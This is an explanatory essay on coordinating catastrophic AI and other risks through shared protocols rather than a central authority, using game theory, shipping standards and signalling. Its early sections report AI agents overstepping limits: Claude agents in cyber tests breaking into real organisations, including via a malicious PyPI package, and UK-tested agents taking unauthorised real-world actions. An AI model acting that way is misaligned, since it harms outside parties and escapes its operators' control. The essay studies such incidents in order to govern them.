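# Coordinating on global catastrophic risks through shared protocols, without a central authority

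## What does it mean to coordinate on a catastrophic risk by protocol?

Coordinating on a catastrophic risk by protocol means agreeing in advance what each party will send the others and when, and what everyone will do on receiving it. The parties rely on this agreement when no one has authority over all of them. Engineers built much of the internet this way. States and AI companies also have no authority above them all, and since the summer of 2026 they have had a practical reason to ask whether the same method could work for them.

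On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later its rival Anthropic began rereading the records of its own security tests to find out whether its Claude models had done anything similar. In three cases, out of 141,006 test runs, Claude, working as an agent (a model that carries out a task of many steps by itself), had set out to break into an imaginary target and ended up inside the systems of a real organisation. One agent got in through a malicious package it had uploaded to PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 outside machines ran the package. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how staff halted all cyber evaluations on the 23rd, had identified all three cases by the 24th, and sent notices to the organisations on the 27th.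 They had still not reached one of the organisations when they told the public on the 30th, and neither of the other two had noticed the intrusion. Every step was a judgement call, including whether to first tell the victims, the government or other developers whose agents might be doing the same, how much detail to give, and whether to act within hours or days. As Lee and Hedlin pointed out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* in October 2026, no federal law in the United States specifically requires an AI company to report a safety incident to the government, though some states have passed laws of their own.

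### What counts as a global catastrophic risk

None of the three break-ins came near a catastrophe. The worst exposed credentials and several hundred rows of one company's database. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a worldwide scale. Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, count only risks that could plausibly lead to the loss of 10% or more of the world's population, which today means over 800 million people. They reserve "existential risk" for threats of human extinction or of a drastic and permanent setback to social progress. Fisher and Sandberg (2022), in *A safe governance space for humanity*, set a much lower threshold of harm to tens of millions of people or trillions of dollars in losses. Covid-19 easily meets the lower threshold but falls far short of the higher one. Nothing in the past century has killed a tenth of humanity,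 so nobody has seen a protocol work or fail in an event of that size, and the evidence comes from smaller events and from large ones that did not happen.

Rhodes and Kemp's 2019 survey for the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish body that works on such risks, covered eight categories of hazard, including nuclear war, pandemics, asteroids, super-volcanoes and AI. It found that international arrangements were fragmented in membership and mandate, and that no central body had the power to coordinate a response or even to look ahead. The arrangements are very uneven across hazards. Chemical weapons have an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), with about 500 staff and some €70 million a year. The convention against biological weapons has a support unit of three people and no inspections; an attempt to negotiate inspections failed in the early 2000s.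 Volcano observatories in 33 countries cooperate through a common network, but there is no standard international system of alert levels, so the same level can mean different things in different places. On advanced AI, the survey found no direct international law, only company self-governance and the work of expert groups.

That last entry is now dated, but the overall picture seems not to have changed. *Conclusion* (Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin-Pape, 2026), the closing chapter of the same foundation's 2026 risk report, still describes governance as fragmented and enforcement as weak.

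### Protocol, standard, treaty, law, agency

In engineering, a protocol is an agreed set of rules for what parties send each other, when they send it, and what they do when they receive it. A standard is a published specification that many parties follow. A protocol becomes a standard when a recognised body approves it or when enough people use it. A signalling standard is a narrower kind of standard that fixes the meaning of a warning, a status or an intention so that every receiver interprets it the same way, and volcanologists do not have one.

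None of this involves compulsion. Volunteers at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) write many of the internet's technical standards. *A Mission Statement for the IETF* (Alvestrand, 2004) describes a standard as an agreement that, for anyone who wants to do a certain thing, "this is the description of how to do it". The IETF does not order anyone to use the description or police those who do. It asks only that people who claim to follow a standard do so.

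Diplomats use the word "protocol" differently, as a name for some treaties. Examples are the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological agents in war, and the Montreal Protocol on substances that damage the ozone layer. A treaty binds the states that join it, a law binds people and companies within a state's jurisdiction, and an agency is an organisation with staff, a budget and a mandate. The effort against chemical weapons combines all of these. The Chemical Weapons Convention is the treaty, the OPCW is the agency, member states pass laws to apply the ban at home, and the fixed routine of declarations and inspections is a protocol in the engineer's sense. A protocol can therefore work alongside an authority, but it is harder to say how much it can achieve without a treaty, laws or an agency.

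### The four parts of a protocol

Every protocol has four parts: a message format, a trigger, an expected response and a means of checking. The Claude break-ins show what each part is for.

The message format settles what the sender must include and in what terms. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, argues that AI lacks such a format. A developer, a foreign evaluator, a cloud provider and a customer may all share one system, so a failure that one of them finds may matter to the others, but a bare warning that "an agent behaved unexpectedly" gives them little to work with. The article proposes a comparable record of the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. Publishing such a format can also make the meaning of a warning what game theorists call common knowledge, which means that everyone knows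 it, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. A receiver can then act without first wondering how everybody else will read the warning.

The next part of a protocol is the trigger, the event that obliges a party to send anything. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies, including the standards institute NIST, published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with advanced AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach the limits its operator has set, explicitly or implicitly, on the task or for the sake of human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. A near miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

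The Claude break-ins would probably have counted, because the definition covers implicit limits. Anthropic had prompted Claude to break in and capture a hidden "flag", wrongly told it that it had no internet access, and set no limit on where to look. But Anthropic judged the episode closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, and a developer who relied on that judgement might conclude that it had nothing to report. Two honest readers could therefore apply the same trigger differently, so that only one of them sends a warning.

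AI developers have worked out the expected response less than any other part of a protocol. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, which was a very good use of the news, but Anthropic did so by choice, and its own post could only encourage other laboratories to do the same. By contrast, Mineur and colleagues note that a coordinated international response to an asteroid begins when the probability of an impact passes 1%. This is roughly an if-then commitment, in which a party promises in advance to take a stated action if a stated trigger occurs. They find nothing comparable for a collapse of the great Atlantic ocean current, which they consider far more likely and just as catastrophic.

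The last element is verification, which means checking that a party does what it has agreed to do. At the end of July, Anthropic was in talks with METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, about a review with access to all the transcripts. Until somebody does such a review, outsiders have only the company's word. Where no check is possible, receivers look for a costly signal, one that an insincere party would be unwilling or unable to send. Announcing break-ins that the victims had not noticed may come close to being such a signal, though a company that expects a leak has reasons to announce them anyway.

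### The five jobs of a central authority

A central authority is a body that can make rules binding on all parties and punish those who break them. The term combines five distinct jobs: writing the rules, maintaining them, running shared infrastructure, checking compliance and punishing breaches. Within a country, the government usually plays some part in all five, which may be why people rarely distinguish between them.

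Someone has to write a protocol's rules, but the writer needs no power over the users. The IETF lets any interested person take part and settles its texts by "rough consensus and running code", meaning the engineers' combined judgement and their experience of building the protocols. Maintaining a protocol is nearly as necessary as writing it. According to Alvestrand, the IETF accepts responsibility for every aspect of a protocol it takes on and does not try to control protocols that belong to others. Anyone may copy the code of open-source software, so if the maintainers do the job badly, users can start a fork, a separate version built from that code. States have no equally easy way out of a treaty they have signed, and the three staff of the biological weapons convention can do very little to keep its members up to date with a fast-moving science.

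Shared infrastructure is sometimes optional. Two governments can exchange warnings over a direct line, but programmers who want to share packages need a registry such as PyPI. Whoever runs such a service gains some power, even without any authority. For example, PyPI's automatic security systems took down Claude's package after about an hour, without needing an order from a court or regulator.

When people call for an authority, they usually want it to check compliance and punish violations, but how much a protocol needs either varies with the problem. In a coordination problem, each party wants to follow the common rule provided that enough others do. A computer that uses a different message format from its neighbours cannot exchange data with them, so the breach is obvious at once and harms whoever commits it. Each new user also makes the common format more useful to the others, which is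 called a network effect. Such a rule is self-enforcing because each party keeps it out of self-interest. In a free-rider problem, each party gains by breaking the rule even when all the others keep it. A state that secretly kept a biological arsenal while everyone else disarmed might believe it would gain in this way, so the lack of inspectors matters a great deal in that case.

American policy in October 2026 shows how far rule-writing can be separated from enforcement, since two bodies wrote rules for AI companies and no one had a stated power to punish violations. On October 9, the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House unit ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI), announced that AI companies had a duty to report incidents. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported the announcement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. Anthropic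 had just disclosed a further batch of incidents, which it had discovered in late September, at least nine days before the announcement, according to the White House's account in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. The Force called notification a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but it named no enforcement mechanism or penalty, as Aydogan (2026) noted in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. The NIST practices, which followed a week later, were more detailed but voluntary.

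### Who would have to take part

Only states can sign treaties or pass laws, and their capacity to deal with AI varies a good deal. Lee and Hedlin put the yearly budget of the main US federal body for testing AI at $15 million, against almost $90 million for the UK's AI Security Institute. Yet American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, compared with one from British developers. China's government has wide powers over its technology companies, but it spreads AI oversight across several ministries and agencies and has no specialised central body for AI safety.

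Frontier developers, the companies or state bodies that train the most capable AI models, have most of the relevant information. At their summit in September 2026, the American and Chinese presidents apparently agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Lee and Hedlin object that neither country's leading companies currently supply the information the channel would need.

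Standards bodies can write a format for that information, but they cannot make anyone fill it in. Rhodes and Kemp judged in their survey that the AI committee the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had set up would have no mandate to deal with the catastrophic uses on its own.

Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities, so they seem well suited to checking warnings, but their tests can also cause incidents. Anthropic traced the Claude break-ins to a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner, Irregular, over whether the test machines could reach the internet. Eurasia Review reports that in the British institute's own tests in July, agents took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs, though investigators found no resulting harm. Evaluators may therefore have to send warnings as well as check those sent by others.

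### Why look for a way round a central authority

The simplest reason to coordinate by protocol is that no world authority exists, and the proposals for new international bodies on AI are still proposals. The closest existing body, the UN Security Council, has a mandate over risks that arise from conflict, but Mineur and colleagues list it among the institutions held back by political gridlock, weak enforcement and chronic underfunding. Treaties also take time, and they require more agreement than a shared message format does. Mineur and colleagues report that diplomacy is too slow and fragmented to keep up with armed forces' adoption of AI, and Lee and Hedlin expect Washington and Beijing to need a long time to reach anything binding and verifiable.

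A central authority could also be dangerous if it succeeded. Fisher and Sandberg's list of global catastrophic risks includes both the collapse of international governance and genocidal totalitarianism. A body strong enough to compel every state would protect against the collapse of governance, but in the wrong hands it might help bring about totalitarianism. A protocol that leaves the existing distribution of power unchanged avoids that particular danger, but any problems with that distribution remain.

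Fisher and Sandberg complain that most schemes in this field begin with a favoured system of governance and then try to fit the world to it. Enthusiasts for protocols are open to the same criticism. Mineur and colleagues conclude from the failings of international institutions that the world needs stronger international law, which hardly supports using protocols to bypass it.

The hardest objection to answer comes from Rhodes and Kemp's finding that even where international law covers a hazard, the institutions often lack clear means of enforcement and have largely failed to solve the underlying collective action problem. If weak enforcement is the problem, a protocol with no enforcement at all seems an odd solution. It could still help where parties are willing to cooperate and only lack a common signal, as with volcano alerts. AI incidents probably involve both a missing common signal and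 a collective action problem. Every developer gains from hearing about the others' accidents and would like the reports in a form it can use. But a developer that reports its own accidents gets bad press and perhaps a lawsuit, while much of the benefit goes to its rivals.

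## When does a shared standard hold without anyone to enforce it?

A standard is self-enforcing when no party would gain by abandoning it while the others keep following it. Game theorists call this situation a Nash equilibrium. Whether a rule for AI developers meets this condition depends on what each developer gains and loses, which is easiest to see in two-player games.

### Three games for two developers

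Suppose developers A and B want to send each other incident reports and must each choose format X or Y. Neither developer prefers one format over the other. In each cell of the table, A's payoff comes first and B's second.

| Pure coordination | B uses X | B uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses X** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses Y** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both matching outcomes are equilibria. If both developers use X and one switches to Y, its payoff falls from 2 to 0, so neither needs an inspector to stop it from switching. The only difficulty is choosing the same format initially. A phone call is enough for that, since A has no reason to lie about which format it plans to use.

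Now suppose that A has already built its systems around X and B has built its own around Y.

| Rival preferences | B uses X | B uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses X** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses Y** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

The matching outcomes are still equilibria, and whichever format the developers settle on will hold without enforcement, but each would like the other to give way. In a third equilibrium, each chooses at random, picking its own favourite three times in five. They then fail to match 13 times out of 25, and each gets an average payoff of 1.2, less than the 2 either could get by accepting the other's format.

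In the prisoner's dilemma, the choice is whether to hold back from a risky training run.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A goes ahead** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each developer gains 1 by going ahead, whatever the other does. In the only equilibrium, both go ahead and get 1, although they would each get 3 if both held back. A phone call doesn't change this, because each developer would still gain by breaking a promise to hold back.

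### The same games between states

In the 1980s, scholars of international relations used these games to explain how states cooperate with no government above them. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) lists Stein (1982) and Snidal (1985) among the main works. In this literature, states need only coordination when they share an aversion to a particular outcome, such as two incompatible telephone systems. Coordination is self-enforcing and can rest on a convention. When their separate choices lead to a result that all of them regret, states need collaboration, which is more formal and includes ways to catch cheats and secure compliance.

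Fearon reports that some scholars thought cooperation was harder in the prisoner's dilemma than in coordination problems, and implied that the prisoner's dilemma was also more common and fundamental in world politics. Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, objected to treating the prisoner's dilemma as the only problem of collective action, and built a separate model of coordination to show how different its properties are. The distinction matters for AI because a protocol with no enforcer would have very little to offer if every measure were a prisoner's dilemma.

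Even when states all want a shared standard, they may disagree about which one. Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, looked at broadcasting, the radio spectrum, telecommunications and remote sensing. He found that states were mostly arguing over which point to choose on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where one party can gain only if another loses, rather than being stuck in an outcome that was bad for all of them. He explains the results by the states' interests and relative power. This is the game of rival preferences on a large scale. States may waste effort on threats to impose their own standard, or they may settle on a compromise that is technically worse than either original. Even a standard that everyone follows willingly may be the one that suited the strongest party, with the others following because the alternative was no standard at all.

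### Ten developers

With more than two parties, the number who have already adopted a standard matters. Suppose that ten developers could adopt a common format for incident reports. Adopting lowers a developer's payoff by 6 but raises it by 2 for each other adopter, whose reports it can now read. With *k* other adopters, its net gain is 2*k* − 6, so a developer gains by adopting once more than three others have. If all ten adopt, each gains 12.

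Suppose instead that the ten developers could adopt a safety restraint, such as a long pause for testing before they train a more capable model. Adopting it also reduces the adopter's payoff by 6, but it makes the world slightly safer, which is worth 1 to each of the ten, including the adopter. A developer is therefore 5 worse off by adopting, whatever the others do. No one adopts, even though each would gain 4 if all of them did (10 in benefits minus 6).

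| Other adopters | Format: adopt | Format: stay out | Restraint: adopt | Restraint: stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 9 | 12 | 0 | 4 | 9 |

The format has two equilibria, one in which nobody adopts it and one in which everybody does, with a tipping point between them. Four developers that adopt it together break even. A fifth then gains 2 by joining, a sixth gains 4, and so on up to the tenth, which gains 12, so the format spreads by itself once four have adopted it. Once all ten have adopted it, the format is hard to dislodge, because seven would have to drop it before the remaining three wanted to. The restraint has no tipping point, because the gap between adopting and staying out is 5 in every row. It does not spread, however many developers have already adopted it.

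A shared standard needs enough users before it can hold without enforcement. If a developer thinks each of the other nine is equally likely to adopt the reporting format, it should adopt only if it puts that likelihood above one in three. *Getting to Zero* (Barrett, 2022) makes the same point about clean technologies that become cheaper as more countries use them. Every country does best if all of them switch, but a country that switches when few others do loses heavily. The paper proposes a treaty in three stages. Countries first decide whether to join, then the members decide together whether to switch, and then the non-members decide whether to switch. Since members switch only if there are enough of them to make it worthwhile, joining early carries no risk, and in the model every country joins and switches. The equivalent for the reporting format would be a pledge that takes effect when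 the fifth developer signs, so that each of the five is sure to gain at least 2.

Who adopts a standard first can also matter. *Tipping Climate Negotiations* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2011) defines a tipping set as the smallest group whose change of course leads everyone else to follow. In one of its examples, each of ten agents gets 0.5 for staying out, or 1 for every other member if it joins, so any single agent can tip the rest. In another, staying out is worth 0.91 to agent 1, 1.82 to agent 2 and so on up to 9.1 for agent 10. If agent 10 joins, agent 1 follows, then agent 2, and the rest join in turn. No other agent can tip the whole group, and agent 10 can also reverse the process by leaving. The paper treats universal membership as an equilibrium here, but that doesn't quite follow from its numbers. Once the other nine have joined, agent 10 gets 9 inside and 9.1 outside, so the others would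 have to pay it a little to stay. The others may therefore be waiting for the party with the most to lose from a standard, and that party may be aware of its leverage.

### Can a bloc or a long memory rescue the restraint?

Some developers might adopt even the restraint if they could act as a bloc. *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), a set of Ruhr University Bochum lecture slides on a 2016 paper by Barrett, presents a model of countries that share a pollution problem. Applied to the ten developers, the model produces a bloc of seven. In a bloc of six, members would only break even by restraining themselves, so they would not do it. In a bloc of seven, each member gains 1 and would lose that gain by leaving, because the other six would then stop restraining themselves.

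The three developers outside the bloc gain 7 each without doing anything, so every member would rather be one of them. The total gain is 28, compared with 40 if all ten took part. A member that secretly went ahead would get 6 instead of 1, so the bloc still needs a way to catch members that break the joint decision.

Repetition can help too. Suppose the developers face the same choice round after round, and all of them will abandon the restraint for good as soon as one does. A developer can then get 4 in every round, or 9 once and nothing afterwards. It will keep to the restraint if it values the next round at five ninths or more of the present one, which requires little patience. But this works only if the others notice a breach soon enough. If a developer values each round at nine tenths of the one before, it gains by cheating if it can go unnoticed for six rounds or more. And the threat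 to stop cooperating later does very little to deter a breach that could itself cause the catastrophe.

### How ports changed the game for oil tankers

Barrett has a more promising idea, which is to change the payoffs so that the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game. In *The Paris Agreement* (2016), he describes the international system as very bad at enforcement and very good at coordination, and asks why negotiators don't use it for coordination. Oil tankers are one of his examples.

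An unloaded tanker is not stable at sea, so the crew takes on water as ballast. If the water goes into the cargo tanks, it mixes with leftover oil, and the crew has to pump it out before loading again. USC Dornsife's *Who Calls the Shots on Ships’ Pollution?* explains that the MARPOL convention on pollution from ships requires ships built after 1983 to carry ballast in separate tanks that never hold oil. Later standards added double hulls. Separate tanks cost the shipowner money, while a cleaner sea benefits everyone, so shipowners left to themselves are in the same position as the developers with the safety restraint.

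A shipping standard can hold without a central enforcer when most ports require it. Barrett, Kaufman and Stiglitz (2024), in *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, point out that MARPOL allows only ships that meet its technical standards to enter ports. The rule also covers ships from countries outside the convention, so an owner can't escape it by registering a ship elsewhere. If only one port in ten required separate ballast tanks, a cheaper tanker without them could still use the other nine, but it has hardly anywhere to go when most ports require them.

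Port governments also have more reason to insist on the new kind of tanker as more owners adopt it. While most tankers are of the old kind, a port that insists on the new kind turns away a lot of business. Once most owners have complied, it loses almost none. Each side's compliance therefore encourages the other's. According to Barrett and his co-authors, more than 99% of oil is now shipped in line with MARPOL's specifications. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, makes the general point that if enough countries switch to a standard with strong network effects, all the rest may gain by switching, despite the temptation to free-ride.

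In the ten-developer example, restraint leaves a developer 5 worse off, so the push has to be worth more than 5. Suppose there are ten equally valuable markets, and an unrestrained developer loses 1 in sales for each market that insists on the restraint. The developer is then better off with restraint once more than five markets insist on it.

It is too optimistic to assume that a market loses nothing when it refuses to trade. In the trade-ban model in the Bochum slides, which has ten developers, members stop trading with non-members and both sides lose. If each side loses 2 per broken link, a developer does better by adopting restraint only once six others have adopted it. If the loss is 1, eight others must have adopted it. However large the loss, at least five others must adopt it first, and if the loss is below about 0.56, staying out is better even when all nine others have joined. With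 a loss of 2 per link and five developers on each side, all ten are worse off than if nobody had adopted restraint.

### What the tanker case depended on

A tanker earns nothing unless it can dock, so every owner needed access to the ports. An inspector can also see whether a ship has separate tanks, and the tanks are still there when the ship leaves. It is much harder to see what the crew does at sea, so ports could make owners build better ships more easily than they could make crews follow the rules. In 2002 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, cited an estimate that illegal discharges from routine operations put more than eight times as much oil into the sea every year as the Exxon Valdez tanker disaster did.

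The threat to refuse must also be credible. The Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, bans trade between members and non-members in ozone-destroying chemicals and in products that contain them. Barrett notes that members never had to use the ban. The threat was credible because members had their own reason to carry it out. Without a ban, production could have moved to countries outside the treaty.

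A standard can also tip because early adopters make it cheaper for those who follow. When the United States moved to unleaded petrol, it paid for the work of finding a substitute for lead and redesigning engines. Japanese and European carmakers sold so many cars in America that they had to build the new engines anyway. Other countries then had to pay for little more than adapting their refineries. Heal and Kunreuther add that Italian filling stations stocked unleaded petrol for German tourists several years before Italy officially adopted it, though they admit that nobody has formally studied this.

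A treaty provably has a tipping set if the burden of joining falls as membership grows, the burden of staying out does not fall, and at some level of membership staying out becomes more burdensome than joining. Shared safety research might meet the first condition if the first developer to make a safeguard work publishes the method. In the ten-developer example, however, research alone would have to reduce the burden of the restraint from 6 to below 1 before a developer would adopt the restraint purely for its own benefit.

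People also fight harder over a proposed rule when they will really have to follow it. In April 2025, members of the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency in charge of MARPOL, voted 63 to 16 for a carbon levy on shipping. Skeptical Science noted that, once adopted, the levy would bind all 108 parties to the relevant part of the convention, which hold about 97% of the world's merchant fleet by tonnage. The United States opposed the levy, and in October the members failed to adopt it. On the podcast Cleaning Up (2025), one speaker suggested that the Americans had fought so hard because compliance with MARPOL is so high. If that's right, the parties to a self-enforcing standard still have conflicts of interest, but they have them earlier, while they are deciding what the standard will be.

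### Which game is each AI measure?

Nobody seems to have measured these payoffs for AI developers, so any sorting of AI measures has to rest on reasoning about their incentives.

Message formats come closest to pure coordination. Few developers are likely to care much about the order of the fields in an incident report, and all of them gain if their software can read everyone else's reports. In the ten-developer example, though, each adopter is worth 2 to the others only because it reports its incidents. A developer could adopt the format, read the others' reports and send none of its own, which would give it the benefit without the bad press. Members could prevent this by sharing reports only with those who share theirs. That would make reporting closer to self-enforcing, but it would also keep some warnings from developers who may urgently need them.

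Agreeing on an incident vocabulary is a coordination game in which the parties prefer different outcomes. Everyone is better off if "control incident" has one meaning, but a developer whose agents often overstep unstated limits will want a definition that leaves those cases out. Once the parties have settled on a meaning, nobody gains much by openly using the term differently, though developers will still be tempted to privately file an awkward case under another heading.

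Evaluation methods are similar, with more money at stake. If laboratories and governments accept the same test, a developer can run it once instead of five times, and buyers can compare the results. Each developer will favour the test that makes its own models look good, but I expect a common method to hold fairly well once the large buyers ask for it.

A published score does not guarantee thorough testing, since a developer can run an agreed test half-heartedly or train its model to pass it.

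Security levels are a mixed case. A company that protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft is protecting its own property, so it has reason to adopt some security even if nobody else does. But it will weigh only its own losses. If a thief could use the model to do great harm, the rest of the world would want stronger protection than the company has reason to adopt, and that extra protection has the same payoffs as the safety restraint. Even protection that benefits its users can be slow to catch on, as HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, was.

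Limits on training look most like the prisoner's dilemma. The developer that holds back bears the whole burden and may lose its lead, while its rivals share the benefit. But Barrett argues that if crossing a known line would certainly bring catastrophe on every country, staying behind it would be an equilibrium, much as countries would act together against an asteroid that was certain to hit. In the ten-developer example, if a single breach would lower every developer's payoff by 100 and the nine others held back, the tenth would get 4 by joining them and −91 by going ahead, so it would hold back without outside pressure. The Bochum slides add that uncertainty about where the line is can turn the problem back into one of free-riding, and experiments on uncertain thresholds support this. AI developers do not agree on where such a line would be, or on whether a given training run would cross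 it.

### Could market access make restraint pay?

Supporters of limits on AI training could answer that ports solved a similar free-rider problem among shipowners. Perhaps large markets could do the same by refusing models from developers that ignore the limits.

This would first require a group of markets worth more to a developer than the lead it gives up by holding back. Such a group is easier to form when there are few producers. Barrett picks out aluminium as a good candidate for its own treaty partly because ten companies make more than half of the world's output. Frontier AI also has few producers, but the leading ones are in the United States and China, so a group of markets that could get the rest to follow would probably have to include both countries. Otherwise, a developer shut out of one could sustain itself on sales in the other.

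The markets would also need something to check at the border, which is harder to find for AI than for tankers. The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol first planned to ban trade in goods made with ozone-destroying chemicals, as well as goods containing them. They dropped the ban on goods made with the chemicals when experts found it impracticable, because such goods need not contain any trace of them. A limit on training is also a rule about how a product is made. A buyer can test a finished model for dangerous abilities but can't reliably work out from it how much computing power was used in training, or what other models the developer has kept to itself. Conditions on market access can therefore enforce a rule that models must pass a repeatable test much better than they can enforce a cap on training.

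A threat to punish violators has to be one that governments would carry out. After the United States imposed steel tariffs in 2002 and lost the case at the World Trade Organization, the European Union prepared tariffs on American goods such as Florida citrus fruit. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. Barrett explains that the threat worked because the injured party would impose the punishment and the target would bear the harm. Under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, by contrast, a country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 in the next period. But the country also had to agree to its next limit, so it could hold out for one generous enough to cancel the penalty.

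Shutting out a leading AI model would be closer to the European tariffs, except that it would also deprive a country's own companies of a tool that their foreign competitors could still use. Barrett warns that more severe punishments are generally less credible, and that harsh trade measures can look illegitimate and provoke retaliation. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, conclude that tying trade to a public good produces a coordination game at best, and countries in such a game can get stuck with nobody taking part.

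Some developers may not need a market, so they would have no reason to fear being shut out of one. A company could use its best model only for its own research, and a state could train one for its armed forces.

### Could insurance?

If insurers charged careless developers much higher premiums, restraint could be worthwhile for a developer even if no other developer adopted the standard. In the ten-developer example, the premiums would have to differ by more than 5.

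Insurance could help a shared standard hold only if developers were liable for the harm they cause, since otherwise they would have nothing to insure. They would also have to buy cover, whether because the law requires it or because customers and lenders insist on it. Insurers would need enough data on past incidents to price the risk, and enough access to tell a careful developer from a careless one. A common reporting format would help with the data, so insurance could strengthen the case for a standard that is already close to self-enforcing. Insurance would depend on courts and legislatures for the rest, so it would still rely on the authority of the state.

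The size of a catastrophe is a more basic obstacle to insurance. A company worth $100 billion that causes $10 trillion of damage can pay for only 1% of it, and bankruptcy would be no worse for the company if the damage were ten times greater. The company has no reason to buy cover for losses it could never be made to pay, and no insurer has the capital to provide that cover. Premiums could therefore make developers more careful about ordinary accidents, such as a break-in at another company, but they would hardly reflect the risk of a global catastrophe. A government that trains its own models would probably not buy insurance at all.

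## What makes a warning or a promise believable to a rival?

A developer that promises to hold back from a risky training run would make the same promise if it planned to go ahead. Game theorists call this cheap talk, meaning a statement the speaker can make at no loss, whether it is true or false. Cheap talk is enough for agreeing on a report format, but not for a prisoner's dilemma, where even a developer that plans to cheat wants its rival to believe the promise. Warnings can be doubtful too, because a developer that tells others a training method is dangerous may be sincere or may want them to drop a method that works.

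### Tying hands and sinking costs

A warning or promise is more believable when the speaker loses something by making it or would lose something by going back on it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) calls the first method sinking costs and the second tying hands. Leaders sink costs when they spend money up front that they can't recover, for example to mobilise troops. They tie their hands when they make a promise in front of an audience, usually voters, who will punish them for breaking it. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, although tying hands creates a greater risk of war. Fearon conceded that the model's reason for ruling out bluffs does not seem to hold in every real case.

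*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies these ideas to AI. A developer ties its hands when it publicly commits to testing its models, because it will lose face if it skips the tests. A government or company sinks costs when it invests heavily in testbeds and other test facilities. The brief adds two other kinds of cost. Some fall due later, such as the cost of continuing to verify AI systems. The sender pays others at the start but can offset them through its later actions, as with investment in more interpretable models.

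A sunk cost is informative only if an insincere party would refuse to pay it. Suppose a rival's trust is worth 8 to a careful developer but only 3 to a careless one, whose conduct will soon reveal its carelessness. If a test facility costs 5, the rival can tell the two apart by whether they build one, because only the careful developer gains by doing so.

The method fails when the stakes are very large. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. If it can't, they might attack before it acquires the technology. Suppose avoiding such an attack is worth 10 to a restrained government and 100 to an aggressive one, which also expects to dominate everyone afterwards. The aggressive government will match any sum the restrained one is willing to pay, so adversaries can't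 learn from the payment which kind of government they face.

A penalty for breaking the promise works better in principle. It doesn't affect the restrained government, and it deters the aggressive one if it exceeds 90, the extra gain from domination. But Patell and Guest doubt that public disapproval could be a large enough penalty. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a country with overwhelming power might no longer care what others think of it. A government's intentions could also change, either because new leaders take over or because the current ones are tempted once domination is within reach. A government could put assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its promise, but this has little precedent and the assets might be worth less than the gains from domination.

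It could also try to make the abuse impossible, for instance by building AI systems that refuse to take part. Adversaries would then have to check that the systems they knew about would refuse, and that no secret ones existed. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which adversaries are unsure whether AI could give such an advantage or whether the United States would abuse it. Partial reassurance might then be enough to prevent an attack.

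Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that states and their leaders generally avoid tying their hands, which means making promises that would be damaging to break. They have good reason to, since circumstances may change and they may then need to break the promise.

### Two generals and a messenger

Even a sincere warning has to arrive, and the sender may need to know that it did. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) analyses this difficulty through the coordinated-attack problem. Generals A and B are camped on two hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose. They have no plan yet and can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Neither will attack without being sure that the other will too.

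1. A sends the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. B now knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows, so A will not attack.
2. B sends back an acknowledgement, and it arrives. A now knows that B has the plan. But B doesn't know that A received the acknowledgement, and knows that A won't attack without it, so B will not attack.
3. A acknowledges the acknowledgement. B is satisfied on that point, but A is now the one who doesn't know whether the last message arrived.

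No number of messages is enough. Suppose some plan worked after a certain number of deliveries. Whoever sent the last message would attack without knowing whether it had arrived. Since the plan guarantees that the generals attack together, the other general would have to attack whether or not the message arrived, so the plan would work without it. By the same argument, the message before that is unnecessary too, and so on, until the plan would have to work with no messages at all, even though B had never heard of it.

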